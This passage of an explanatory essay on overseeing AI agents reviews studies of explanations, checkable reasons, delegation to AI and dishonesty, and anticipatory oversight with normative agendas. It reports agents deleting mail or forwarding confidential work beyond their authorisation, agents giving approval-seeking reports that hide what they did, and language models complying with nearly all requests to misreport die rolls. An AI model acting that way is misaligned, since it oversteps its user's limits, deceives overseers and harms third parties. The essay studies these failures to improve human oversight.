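When the office manager decides whether to use her agent again, she is in a similar position to someone training one. An agent that read all forty messages and one that deleted everything older than thirty days may leave her with equally tidy inboxes. If she judges them by the result, she will trust both equally until the second deletes something she needed.

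### Explanations that persuade

Asking each agent to explain itself may not help her tell the two apart. Experiments with simpler AI systems suggest that an explanation often makes people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it.

Before chatbots were common, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They received a recommended answer from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

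People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. But showing explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Earlier studies had reported more favourable results for explanations, probably because the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, as Bansal and colleagues found. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people working with the AI 74.6%. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results, even if the explanation doesn't help them spot its mistakes. If they accepted ten more recommendations, they would get about 8.7 of those cases right on average, against about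 five by their own judgement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with language models, and two things that helped. In the study, 308 people saw difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

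| Feature of the response | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, though by less than with an explanation | Lower |

Participants also relied less on an incorrect answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

The result for contradictions is less secure than the others, because only three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained one, and these contradictions occurred naturally instead of being randomly assigned. More capable models will probably contradict themselves less often, even when they are wrong, so readers may get this warning less often. Sources also have a weakness, because they made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely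 clicked on the links.

Both experiments concerned answers to questions, not agents' reports on their own actions. For such a report, the closest equivalent of a source would be a log entry, a list of deleted messages or a comparison of a file before and after the agent changed it. This evidence would probably help for the same reason, but neither experiment tested it.

### Words that win approval and words that a reader can check

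In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes two uses of language in delegation that help describe what these explanations lack. Cybernetic language coordinates action, as in "Pass the salt," which succeeds when the world comes to match the words. Epistemic language coordinates understanding, as in an explanation of a proof, which succeeds when the words match the facts and the listener can check that they do. This is close to Anscombe's contrast between a shopper's list of what to buy and a detective's list of what the shopper bought.

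Lumbroso sees nothing wrong with either use. He objects to statements that look like explanations but serve only to get approval. His example is an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". A merge conflict arises when two sets of changes affect the same lines of code and the software can't combine them, so someone has to choose. An agent might write this sentence as a true account of a considered choice, or because such sentences usually satisfy reviewers. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

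Lumbroso proposes checking whether an agent reports a consequential choice together with the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that a third party can test. Suppose the agent adds that it kept the newer version because the older one still used an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that the team had removed. A reviewer can check whether the older code uses that endpoint and whether the endpoint is gone. The reason also implies that if the newer code had been the version using the removed endpoint, the agent should have kept the older code.

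Checking those facts doesn't establish that the agent based its choice on them. An agent that always keeps the newer version could look for a respectable reason afterwards. Lumbroso therefore suggests a further step, in which someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if a particular fact were different. A tester then gives the same model the original and altered tasks, without the record, and compares its choices with the prediction.

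| Task | An agent that avoids the removed endpoint | An agent that always keeps the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| The older code uses the removed endpoint | Keeps the newer code | Keeps the newer code |
| The newer code uses it | Keeps the older code | Keeps the newer code |
| The older code uses it, and a comment has different wording | Keeps the newer code | Keeps the newer code |

The two agents make the same choice in the original task and could describe it in the same words. Their choices differ only in the second row. The third row is a control, since changing a comment shouldn't affect either agent's decision. If it did, the agent would be relying on something its report left out or behaving inconsistently.

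A failed prediction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the report was a gloss. The new run may lack context that the agent had the first time, or the model may answer the same question differently on different days. A successful prediction shows that the record can be used to predict what the model does, but parts of the record may still be false. The extra runs take time, and Lumbroso recommends them for occasional audits of a sample of decisions.

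One of Lumbroso's own software projects shows how a checkable reason can expose a mistake. A draft record recommended that an option be off by default. Before anyone made the change, a collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off by default since 2022. The project withdrew the recommendation and kept the error in the record. Lumbroso doesn't claim that the record-keeping led to the discovery, and a careful reviewer might have found the mistake anyway.

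The evidence for the test is thin. Lumbroso describes his paper as a position paper and says he has not yet run the full test on any case. People and agents may also find the condition hard to write. In an audit of records from his own practice, all ten conditions were the wrong kind, because they stated how difficult it would be to reverse a choice instead of what would justify reversing it. For example, a reviewer can't judge from "Switching would take a week" whether the agent chose well.

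Giving a reason with a condition attached could be most useful where agents supervise other agents. If each agent passes on only its approval, the person at the top has to trust every agent in the chain. When the reason and its condition are passed up with the work, anyone along the way who has the necessary knowledge can check them.

### How much a report can settle

The office manager could ask her agent for a more useful report. It would use the mail service's log to list every message and what happened to it. It would also state the rule the agent applied and, for doubtful messages, what would have changed the decision. Finally, it would name anything the agent could not open or did not check, which Lumbroso's convention requires in every completion report. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the most errors when they had a similar list of requirements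 and assumptions.

She can use the list to find out what the agent did, provided the mail service keeps the log and the agent can't alter it. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest that software supply evidence, such as screenshots or short replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own account. One participant in their survey had stopped trusting the agent's summaries and reviewed every change to the code before accepting it.

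Even a complete list takes time to read, and spot checks mainly catch mistakes that the agent repeats. Suppose she examines ten of the forty messages at random. If the agent wrongly deleted five, she has about a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. If it wrongly deleted only one, her chance of finding it is 25%.

A user can decide what to check more easily if the agent states the conditions under which it acted. If the agent reports that it deleted an invoice only when it found a payment confirmation, and there were four invoices, she can check those four and ignore the newsletters. This works only for mistakes that the report gives her reason to suspect. If the agent misfiled a contract as a newsletter, it would not have listed the contract among the doubtful cases, so she would not know to check it.

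A report can tell the office manager less about why the agent acted as it did. If a condition still holds when someone changes the task, she can use it to predict the agent's choices, which is much of what she wants from a reason. But it doesn't reveal the process inside the model, and Lumbroso cites research in which models' stated reasoning left out features that had influenced their answers. People's explanations of their own choices can fail in the same way, as the shoppers with the identical stockings showed. But she can give the agent the same task again with one detail changed, a test she couldn't run on herself because she would remember the first attempt.

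Suppose an agent deletes a user's March invoice and reports the deletion afterward. By then she can't prevent it, and at best she can restore the invoice if it is still in the trash when she reads the report. No report, whenever it arrives, can establish whether her request allowed the agent to delete the invoice.

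## Die-roll experiments on people who delegate

So far, the office manager has wanted to know what her agent did, but a principal who can gain from something she would be ashamed to order has a reason to keep her request vague and not read the report too closely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments testing whether people use machines in this way. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*.

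### Ten rolls of a die

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

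| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | All ten reports matched the rolls | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each face of the die | All six rules matched | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | The accurate set, out of three | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end, out of seven settings | About 15% |

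In a second study, with 801 people, those offered the program could decide whether to use it. About half used it, however they had to instruct it, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study who had no choice. The program therefore doesn't seem to have mainly attracted people who already meant to cheat.

The fall from 95% to 15% probably overstates the difference in dishonesty, because the dial had only one honest setting. Someone who set it at random would count as honest one time in seven, or 14%. If the settings were evenly spaced, choosing the one next to full accuracy meant claiming only about four extra cents. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported, so the result doesn't depend on these categories alone.

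### Instructions in ordinary language

People usually instruct today's agents in words, not with a dial. In the third study, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human delegate and an AI model. Going by what participants said they wanted, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person.

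Written instructions can still be vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who left the decision to the machine but said, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent readers thought 40% of the instructions were requests to cheat, while the writers acknowledged 25%. Some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it, or the readers may have seen hints that nobody intended.

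The larger difference was that AI delegates followed dishonest instructions more often than human delegates did. Köbis and colleagues had 975 other people carry out the instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for matching what the principal wanted. Many still reported honestly when the principal asked them to report ten sixes. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

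A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. In this study, principals did ask for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human delegates to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human delegates complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

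Cheating can increase when delegates comply more often, even if principals don't ask for it more often. In the die task, principals asked for full cheating in 55 of the instructions they wrote for machines. At these compliance rates, GPT-4o would carry out about 54 of them, and human delegates at most about 22. But all four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models may refuse more often.

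### Gaining from a vague request

Köbis and colleagues explain the principals' behaviour by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie. With the dial, she can set profit as the goal without saying how to reach it. Suppose cheating would earn her 25 cents, and she would give up 40 cents to avoid ordering a lie but only 15 to avoid setting a goal that probably leads to one. She would then cheat with the dial but not with the rules.

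The order of the results fits this explanation, but vagueness can't account for all of them. Honesty fell from 95% to about 75% when participants wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Writing a dishonest rule once may be easier than lying roll after roll. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from participants' behavior rather than their reported feelings.

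If the explanation is right, some overseers will not want to close the epistemic gap. Suppose the office manager asks an agent to file her travel expenses and "get back as much as you can", and the agent claims a dinner with a friend as a client meeting. If its report listed this claim, she would have to correct it or knowingly accept it, but a report that says only "Expenses submitted" lets her avoid the choice. Previews and logs help only an overseer who is willing to look at them. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people avoid such reports, but in a supplementary study, principals who could see delegates' past reports preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine. Trust based on an accurate record can therefore lead a principal to choose an agent because it cheats for her.

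Other experiments suggest that people use AI to avoid blame. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants delegated 42% of their decisions when others could not see that they had delegated, and 38% when others could. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Participants chose whether to involve the AI, and those with more generous dispositions were more likely to do so, which makes it less plausible that AI users gave less because they were more selfish to begin with.

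*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated their part in a game about a shared risk. A player who holds back in such a game endangers her own money as well as everyone else's. The die task has no shared loss, which may be why delegation made people behave worse there.

### Feeling that one did it

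Cheating through a machine may also be easier because the result feels less like one's own doing. The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. It differs from the knowledge of one's own action that Anscombe described, since a person can know that she gave an order and still hardly feel that she caused the result.

Besides asking people how much control they felt, psychologists use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When a person presses a button and a beep follows, she tends to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the interval seems shorter. If something else moves her finger, the interval tends to seem longer.

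To measure the effect, researchers have a participant watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, and ask where it was when she pressed a key or heard a beep. From her errors, they subtract those she makes when a press causes no beep or a beep comes without a press. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used this method with 18 people and a beep that came 250 milliseconds after the action. With a keypad, the press seemed to come 7 milliseconds later than it did and the beep 36 milliseconds earlier, which shortened the perceived interval to about 207 milliseconds. When participants tapped their own arm instead, it shrank to about 141 milliseconds. Coyle and colleagues concluded that tapping the skin gives a stronger sense of agency than pressing a keypad.

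In a second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer to a target while the computer pulled the pointer towards it. Participants estimated the time between hitting the target and hearing a beep. Mild help made no difference to their estimates, medium help lengthened them by about 26 milliseconds, and strong help lengthened them no further. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer can help up to some point before people lose the feeling of control. The overall effect only just reached statistical significance, so it is uncertain where that point lies.

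Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied a task closer to overseeing an agent in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to steer it around other traffic. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. As the level rose, the computer took over first the choice, then the setting, and finally the button press. With each increase, the interval before the result seemed longer to participants, and they gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre.

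At the third level, the participant only pressed a button to engage a heading that the computer had chosen and set, much like approving a permission prompt. The manoeuvre still required the press, but participants felt less responsible for causing it than when they had also made the earlier decisions. So a person asked to approve each action may keep formal control without feeling that the action is hers.

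Giving orders in words also seems to weaken the sense of agency. Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015), in *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*, found less binding with voice commands than with a keyboard. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. Giving orders to a person can have a similar effect. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

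### What binding measures

Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to experiments that found similar binding without any intended action, and argues that people may perceive two events as closer in time because they take one to be the cause of the other. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, describe one such experiment, in which people only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key.

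In their own experiment, Woolford and Suzuki had people press virtual buttons alone, with a computer or with another person. In the shared conditions, both partners steered one cursor through motorised arms. Binding did not differ significantly among the three conditions. People who reported more agency showed stronger binding when they worked with another person, but not when they worked with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effect.

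In the aircraft experiment, Berberian and colleagues found a strong correlation between binding and participants' ratings, but both changed steadily with the level of automation, so the two would correlate even if binding tracked prediction and the ratings tracked agency. The ratings are more direct evidence that people felt less like the cause, although participants may have been reporting what they knew about the controls rather than what they felt.

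Self-reports and binding can also give conflicting results. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI, but binding indicated a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. An employer who wants to know whether overseers feel responsible should therefore ask them and not rely on binding alone.

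### Overseers with fewer options

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched a delivery drone run into ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it never removed the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

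People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in this experiment, restricting the options improved decisions only when it left a single one, which was also the condition in which people felt less responsible.

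Participants could always reject the last remaining option, as a developer can refuse a command in a permission prompt, but they rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions across the experiment. Faas and colleagues regard doing nothing as a pseudo-choice here because it could not resolve the situation. Refusing a coding agent's command is often a real alternative, so developers may feel more responsible for their approvals than the single-option group did.

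The lower ratings may have been accurate, since these participants did have less control. If anything, people with six options felt too responsible for the final crash, because none of their options would have prevented it. They had also probably caused more crashes in earlier rounds, which could have raised their ratings.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied overseers who could take decisions back. Each of 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting robots. The robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and passed decisions that scored above a threshold to the human. One robot used a threshold of 3.5 and handed over 71% of the decisions. The more autonomous one used 5.0 and handed over 19%.

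Participants rated the less autonomous robot slightly higher for moral trust, at 5.81 against 5.44 out of 7, and overrode its allocation of decisions less often. They trusted the two robots' abilities about equally. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the robots, and 22 of those preferred the less autonomous one. The preference for involvement is therefore weaker than it first appears, and many overseers might not notice if an agent began making more decisions itself.

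Verhagen and colleagues also varied the explanations. Some participants saw only the predicted sensitivity, some saw which facts had contributed to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences took decisions back more often. This was especially true of sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept. Even so, participants overall took back only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought this robot should not have kept.

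### Small sums and conduct at work

In the die-roll experiments, participants had only 25 cents at stake, and cheating took money only from a research budget. But Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating in die-roll tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. The tax task also has a long record of matching real tax behaviour, and cheating in it took money from a charity that most participants supported.

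This evidence shows that people who cheat in the laboratory are more likely to cheat elsewhere, but not that the same percentage will do so. An employee may have thousands of dollars to gain, but she can also lose her job, and she may know the person she is cheating. The baseline rate of honesty in the experiments was probably high, because participants saw the rolls on a screen and could suspect that the researchers saw them too. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a review of die-roll experiments in which people took about 25% of the possible gains from lying. If employees already cheat often without delegating, delegation can't increase their cheating as much.

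Participants may also have taken the dial as permission to cheat. The researchers supplied a setting called "maximize profit", and a participant could reasonably have thought that using it was part of the task. Renaming the ends of the dial made no difference, but both versions offered profit as a goal. Workplace software can give the same impression, for instance when a manager can enter only a revenue target into a pricing tool. The order of the four methods is therefore more likely to hold at work than the exact percentages.

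### Remedies

Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings to the models: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that false reports are dishonest, and a prohibition. They placed each warning in either the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. The prohibition in the user's message worked best. In the die task, the three newer models complied with most requests for full cheating under every other combination, while GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to every combination.

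This remedy is awkward to use, because a principal who wants the agent to cheat will not add the prohibition herself. Her employer could add it automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule for it.

Letting people keep the task may help more. After trying both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the natural-language and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. In the second die-roll study, about half kept the task when they could. If they were as honest as the group that had no program, about 55% of all participants offered the dial would have been honest, compared with 15% when everyone had to use it. But giving up delegation would be expensive for an office with hundreds of expense claims to file.

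Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding interfaces that let principals claim ignorance of what the machine will do. Verhagen and colleagues' result suggests that one way to do this is to state the consequences before the agent acts. The expenses agent could tell the office manager that it is about to claim a dinner with a friend as a client meeting and ask her to confirm. She could still agree, but she would have to approve the false claim explicitly. Participants in the firefighting experiment had nothing to gain from a bad decision, so researchers would need to test whether the same explanation restrains people who do.

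A manager who profits from an agent's cheating is the wrong person to review its work. Her employer could ask someone else to compare a sample of expense claims with the receipts. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would help the reviewer find false claims. The reviewer could also see from the log that the manager had asked for as much money as possible, but not whether she had expected the agent to lie.

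## Setting the rules before the agent acts

The manager's employer could also act earlier by having her write down what the agent may claim and when it must ask before filing. Baum and colleagues call this approach anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts work, the principal sets out rules, values and the conditions under which it must ask. She later inspects what it did and revises what she wrote. They recommend this approach for agents that act too often for anyone to check each action. They also argue that the person who sets the rules must answer for the results, even if she did nothing wrong.

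### Too many messages to check

One example is a secretary agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, and some of this mail is confidential.

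Suppose the agent handles 40 messages an hour and the researcher needs 30 seconds to check each one. She would spend 20 minutes of every hour checking, and the agent would have to wait whenever she was teaching. Baum and colleagues argue that checking everything this way would turn the agent's work into a series of single decisions for her to approve, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. She might also start approving without reading, as many users of Claude Code did.

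Or she could look for patterns at the end of each week. This leaves the agent free to work, but the harm may have happened by the time she looks. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent declines meetings for reasons that make sense individually, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, which their supervisor would never have chosen. In another case, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each has some reason to see it, but she would not have allowed it to circulate so widely.

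The researcher also needs to see several cases before she can recognise a pattern. If the agent could reasonably decline one student request in five, a single refusal is little evidence of a problem. Three refusals in a row would be good evidence, since they would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time, but by then the agent would have turned three students away. She can apologise to them and offer new dates, whereas she has no way to recall the manuscript once the agent has sent it.

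### A sample agenda

Baum and colleagues call the principal's written rules a normative agenda. They expect it to contain four kinds of content, and the researcher's might begin like this:

| Content | What the researcher might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer everyone who needs a reply within one working day. If requests compete for my time, supervising students comes before press and routine administration. |
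| Authorisation boundaries | You may sort mail, send routine replies and book free slots. You may not send unpublished work to anyone but its authors, agree to a funder's terms or delete mail. |
| Considerations | I am responsible for my students' progress, so short notice is not a good reason to refuse them. You may decline journalists I don't know, but not a journalist who has worked with the group. |
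| Escalation triggers | Ask me before you refuse the same student twice or refuse three students in a week, if two of these rules conflict, or if you can't tell whether a document is confidential. |

Some of the researcher's rules come from roles she already has. Her university's confidentiality policy binds her as an employee, and she has a duty to her students as their supervisor. Her roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She may not notice that she has to choose between them until she sees which one the agent put first.

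She will probably leave things out of the first version of the agenda. She might add the rule about short notice only after reading a week of refusals. Baum and colleagues therefore describe a repeating cycle in which the principal writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she reads the results and revises it. She can also find cases in the results where she isn't sure what she wants, or where a student or collaborator objects to what the agent did.

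The agenda includes considerations because no list of rules would cover every message. Baum and colleagues want it written as reasons, which a further fact can outweigh. For example, the permission to decline a journalist no longer applies if she turns out to be an old collaborator. If the researcher had written only "decline all press requests", the agent could follow the rule and still turn away someone the researcher wanted to talk to.

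But reasons leave more to the agent's judgement. The mail service can block attachments from the manuscripts folder, but it can't make the agent take students' progress seriously. Baum and colleagues therefore combine training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda with limits inside the agent's own software and in the systems around it. The researcher should use those surrounding systems to enforce anything the agent must not misread.

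### What is left for the overseer to do

The proposal builds on the work of Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people supervise automated machines. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring the machine, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The researcher plans by deciding how to treat student requests, and teaches by writing the agenda and configuring the agent. She monitors the agent as it handles her mail and intervenes by correcting or stopping it. She learns by reading the record and revising the agenda.

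Operators in the simulated pasteurisation plant spent their time monitoring and intervening. People find monitoring the hardest function to keep up because their attention drifts, and with a fast agent it uses up the time delegation was supposed to save. Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the overseer's effort to planning and teaching before the run and learning after it. The overseer still intervenes during the run, but mainly when an escalation trigger fires.

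This depends on something detecting that a trigger has been met. Ordinary software can count refusals to the same student, so that trigger should work even if the agent has misunderstood its task. The trigger "If you can't tell whether a document is confidential" is less reliable, because an agent that mistakes a manuscript for a public paper won't be unsure and so will have nothing to report.

To answer whether this amounts to control, Baum and colleagues use Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to take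 moral responsibility for it.

A system can track some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues call the reasons for braking or merging proximal and the driver's larger plan distal. The secretary agent had a proximal reason for each refusal but missed the distal one, the researcher's commitment to her students. When she answers her own mail, she takes that commitment into account in every message without having to write it down. The agenda is an attempt to give the agent something similar.

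She could test tracking directly. Baum and colleagues suggest trying draft agendas on simulated or isolated runs, so she could have the agent reprocess last week's mail without the rule about short notice. If it refuses the same students either way, the rule is having no effect.

Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks. The researcher knows what she owes her students but probably has only a rough idea of what the agent can do. The provider's engineers understand the agent better but don't know about her students. Unless someone learns enough about both the agent and the students, the person best placed to take responsibility may not understand the system.

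### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which anticipatory oversight can break down. The same leaked manuscript could result from any of them:

| Failure | What happened | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda never mentioned unpublished work | The researcher |
| Translation | The agenda forbade sending it, but the software passed the rule on as "be careful with attachments" | The provider |
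| Compliance | The agent had the full rule and sent the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The log showed a wrong forward on Monday, nobody read it, and the agent sent four more | The researcher, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

To tell these apart, an investigator would need the agenda as the researcher wrote it, the instructions the agent had when it acted, and a log of what it did. Summer Yue's deleted email shows why the agent's instructions at that moment matter. The deletion was a translation failure if compaction removed her instruction to wait, and a compliance failure if the agent still had the instruction and ignored it. The provider is responsible in both cases, but better memory handling would fix only the translation failure.

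The line between specification and compliance is less clear than it looks in the table. If the agent sends a funder draft budget figures because it classed the email as a "routine reply", the provider can say that the researcher should have defined "routine", and the researcher can say that any sensible assistant would have asked. An agenda written as reasons will lead to more such disputes than one written as fixed rules.

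Even a good agenda does little if agents often break it, as they did in the benchmarks on overstepping. Baum and colleagues require the technology to preserve the agenda's reasons and exceptions, keep a record that the principal can realistically check against them, and put revisions into effect promptly. They find the evidence from deployed agents sobering, and say that if high-risk systems can't meet these requirements yet, people should postpone using them rather than lower the standard.

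### Answering for harm without fault

Harm can occur even when the agenda was reasonable and the researcher inspected the results carefully. For example, the agent might put notes from a confidential draft into a calendar invitation, where an outsider can read them because of a sharing setting nobody knew about. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. The researcher neither controlled nor foresaw the leak, and the agent can't bear responsibility, so it may seem that nobody is responsible.

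Baum and colleagues reply that she still has to answer for it. They adopt Maximilian Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability. The word "strict" comes from law, where responsibility for a strict offence doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. The researcher owes an account of what happened and of her reasons for setting up the agent as she did. She owes it to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected, such as the collaborator whose draft leaked.

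Having to answer for a result is different from being to blame for it. She may be able to justify the result by showing nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting it was wrong but showing she could not reasonably have known. She could also show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that guarding against it was not part of her role. Blame is appropriate only if she has no adequate answer. The collaborator is entitled to a response even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

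The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The researcher had no chance to prevent this leak when it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and she used it by writing, checking and revising the agenda.

The reply depends on how broadly one describes the harm. The researcher could have guarded against "leaks of confidential work" but hardly against "leaks through calendar notes". Descriptions as narrow as the second reopen the gap, while very broad ones, such as "harm to colleagues", would make her answerable for almost anything. Baum and colleagues count only the harms her role requires her to guard against. That works for confidential drafts, which the head of a research group must obviously protect, but many people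 who use agents have no role that defines their duties so clearly.

Calderonio (2025) is more hesitant about a similar case in *The Start Button Problem*. He imagines an automated car factory that starts when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. He thinks it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for a result she could neither foresee nor control, but he denies that the robots decided anything. Strict answerability helps here because the person can owe an explanation without being to blame for the redesign. Baum and colleagues also reject the assumption that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, so the researcher and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

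The burden may be bearable if she only has to explain what happened. At 40 messages an hour, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, the agent handles 70,400 messages. If one in 10,000 harms somebody, she would have to give about seven explanations a year. Making her pay compensation each time, though she had done nothing wrong, would be much harsher.

Moral luck is a further objection. Suppose two researchers write identical agendas and inspect them equally well, but only one happens to use a calendar with the bad sharing setting, so only she has a leak to explain. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal only shifts luck from how the agent behaves to whether the principal's agenda anticipates the cases that come up. They reply that the principal is answerable however those cases turn out, and that excuses protect her from blame for what she could not have anticipated.

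This protects the unlucky researcher from unfair blame, but luck still largely determines who has to explain themselves, since nobody will ask the other researcher about a leak that didn't happen. Reviewing near misses would make luck matter less. If a department reviewed the agendas of everyone using the same calendar, both researchers would have to explain the same omission.

### Paperwork that looks like control

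Anticipatory oversight produces agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that these can create an illusion of control, because an organisation can produce them all without affecting what the agent does. They say their framework can't prevent the illusion but makes it easier to recognise. For example, a real agenda gives reasons, and a real inspection looks at how actions add up over time.

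Both signs are easy to fake, since a language model could write a thoughtful agenda and a plausible inspection report in a minute. Better evidence would come from removing a rule in a test run to see whether the agent follows the agenda, and planting a known error in the log to see whether the researcher reads it.

The agent handles 1,600 messages in a five-day week, so reading the log properly takes time. Spot-checking 80 messages at a minute each would take an hour and twenty minutes, and would probably still miss a mistake that the agent made only a few times. She could find the problem with students much faster by counting refusals by type of sender, but that count would miss a single leaked manuscript. She needs both kinds of check, and she also needs a limit set in advance to prevent a manuscript from being leaked.

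Baum and colleagues say that an unsupported principal will fail at this even if the technology is sound, so employers must set aside time for it. Mitchell and colleagues say that oversight today falls almost entirely on users, although developers and employers should share it. An agenda could make this imbalance worse if a provider blamed the user for every harm she had not ruled out.

The agenda also does nothing to keep the researcher competent to judge the agent's work. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation. Four resemble parts of anticipatory oversight: the user authorises the delegation, limits its scope, can understand what the agent did and why, and can interrupt or revise the delegation. The fifth is that repeated delegation must not weaken the user's ability to supervise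 and judge. If an agent answers her students for two years, the researcher may no longer know them well enough to notice that it is treating one of them badly. She could keep answering some of the correspondence herself, though she would save less time.

### Delegation along a chain

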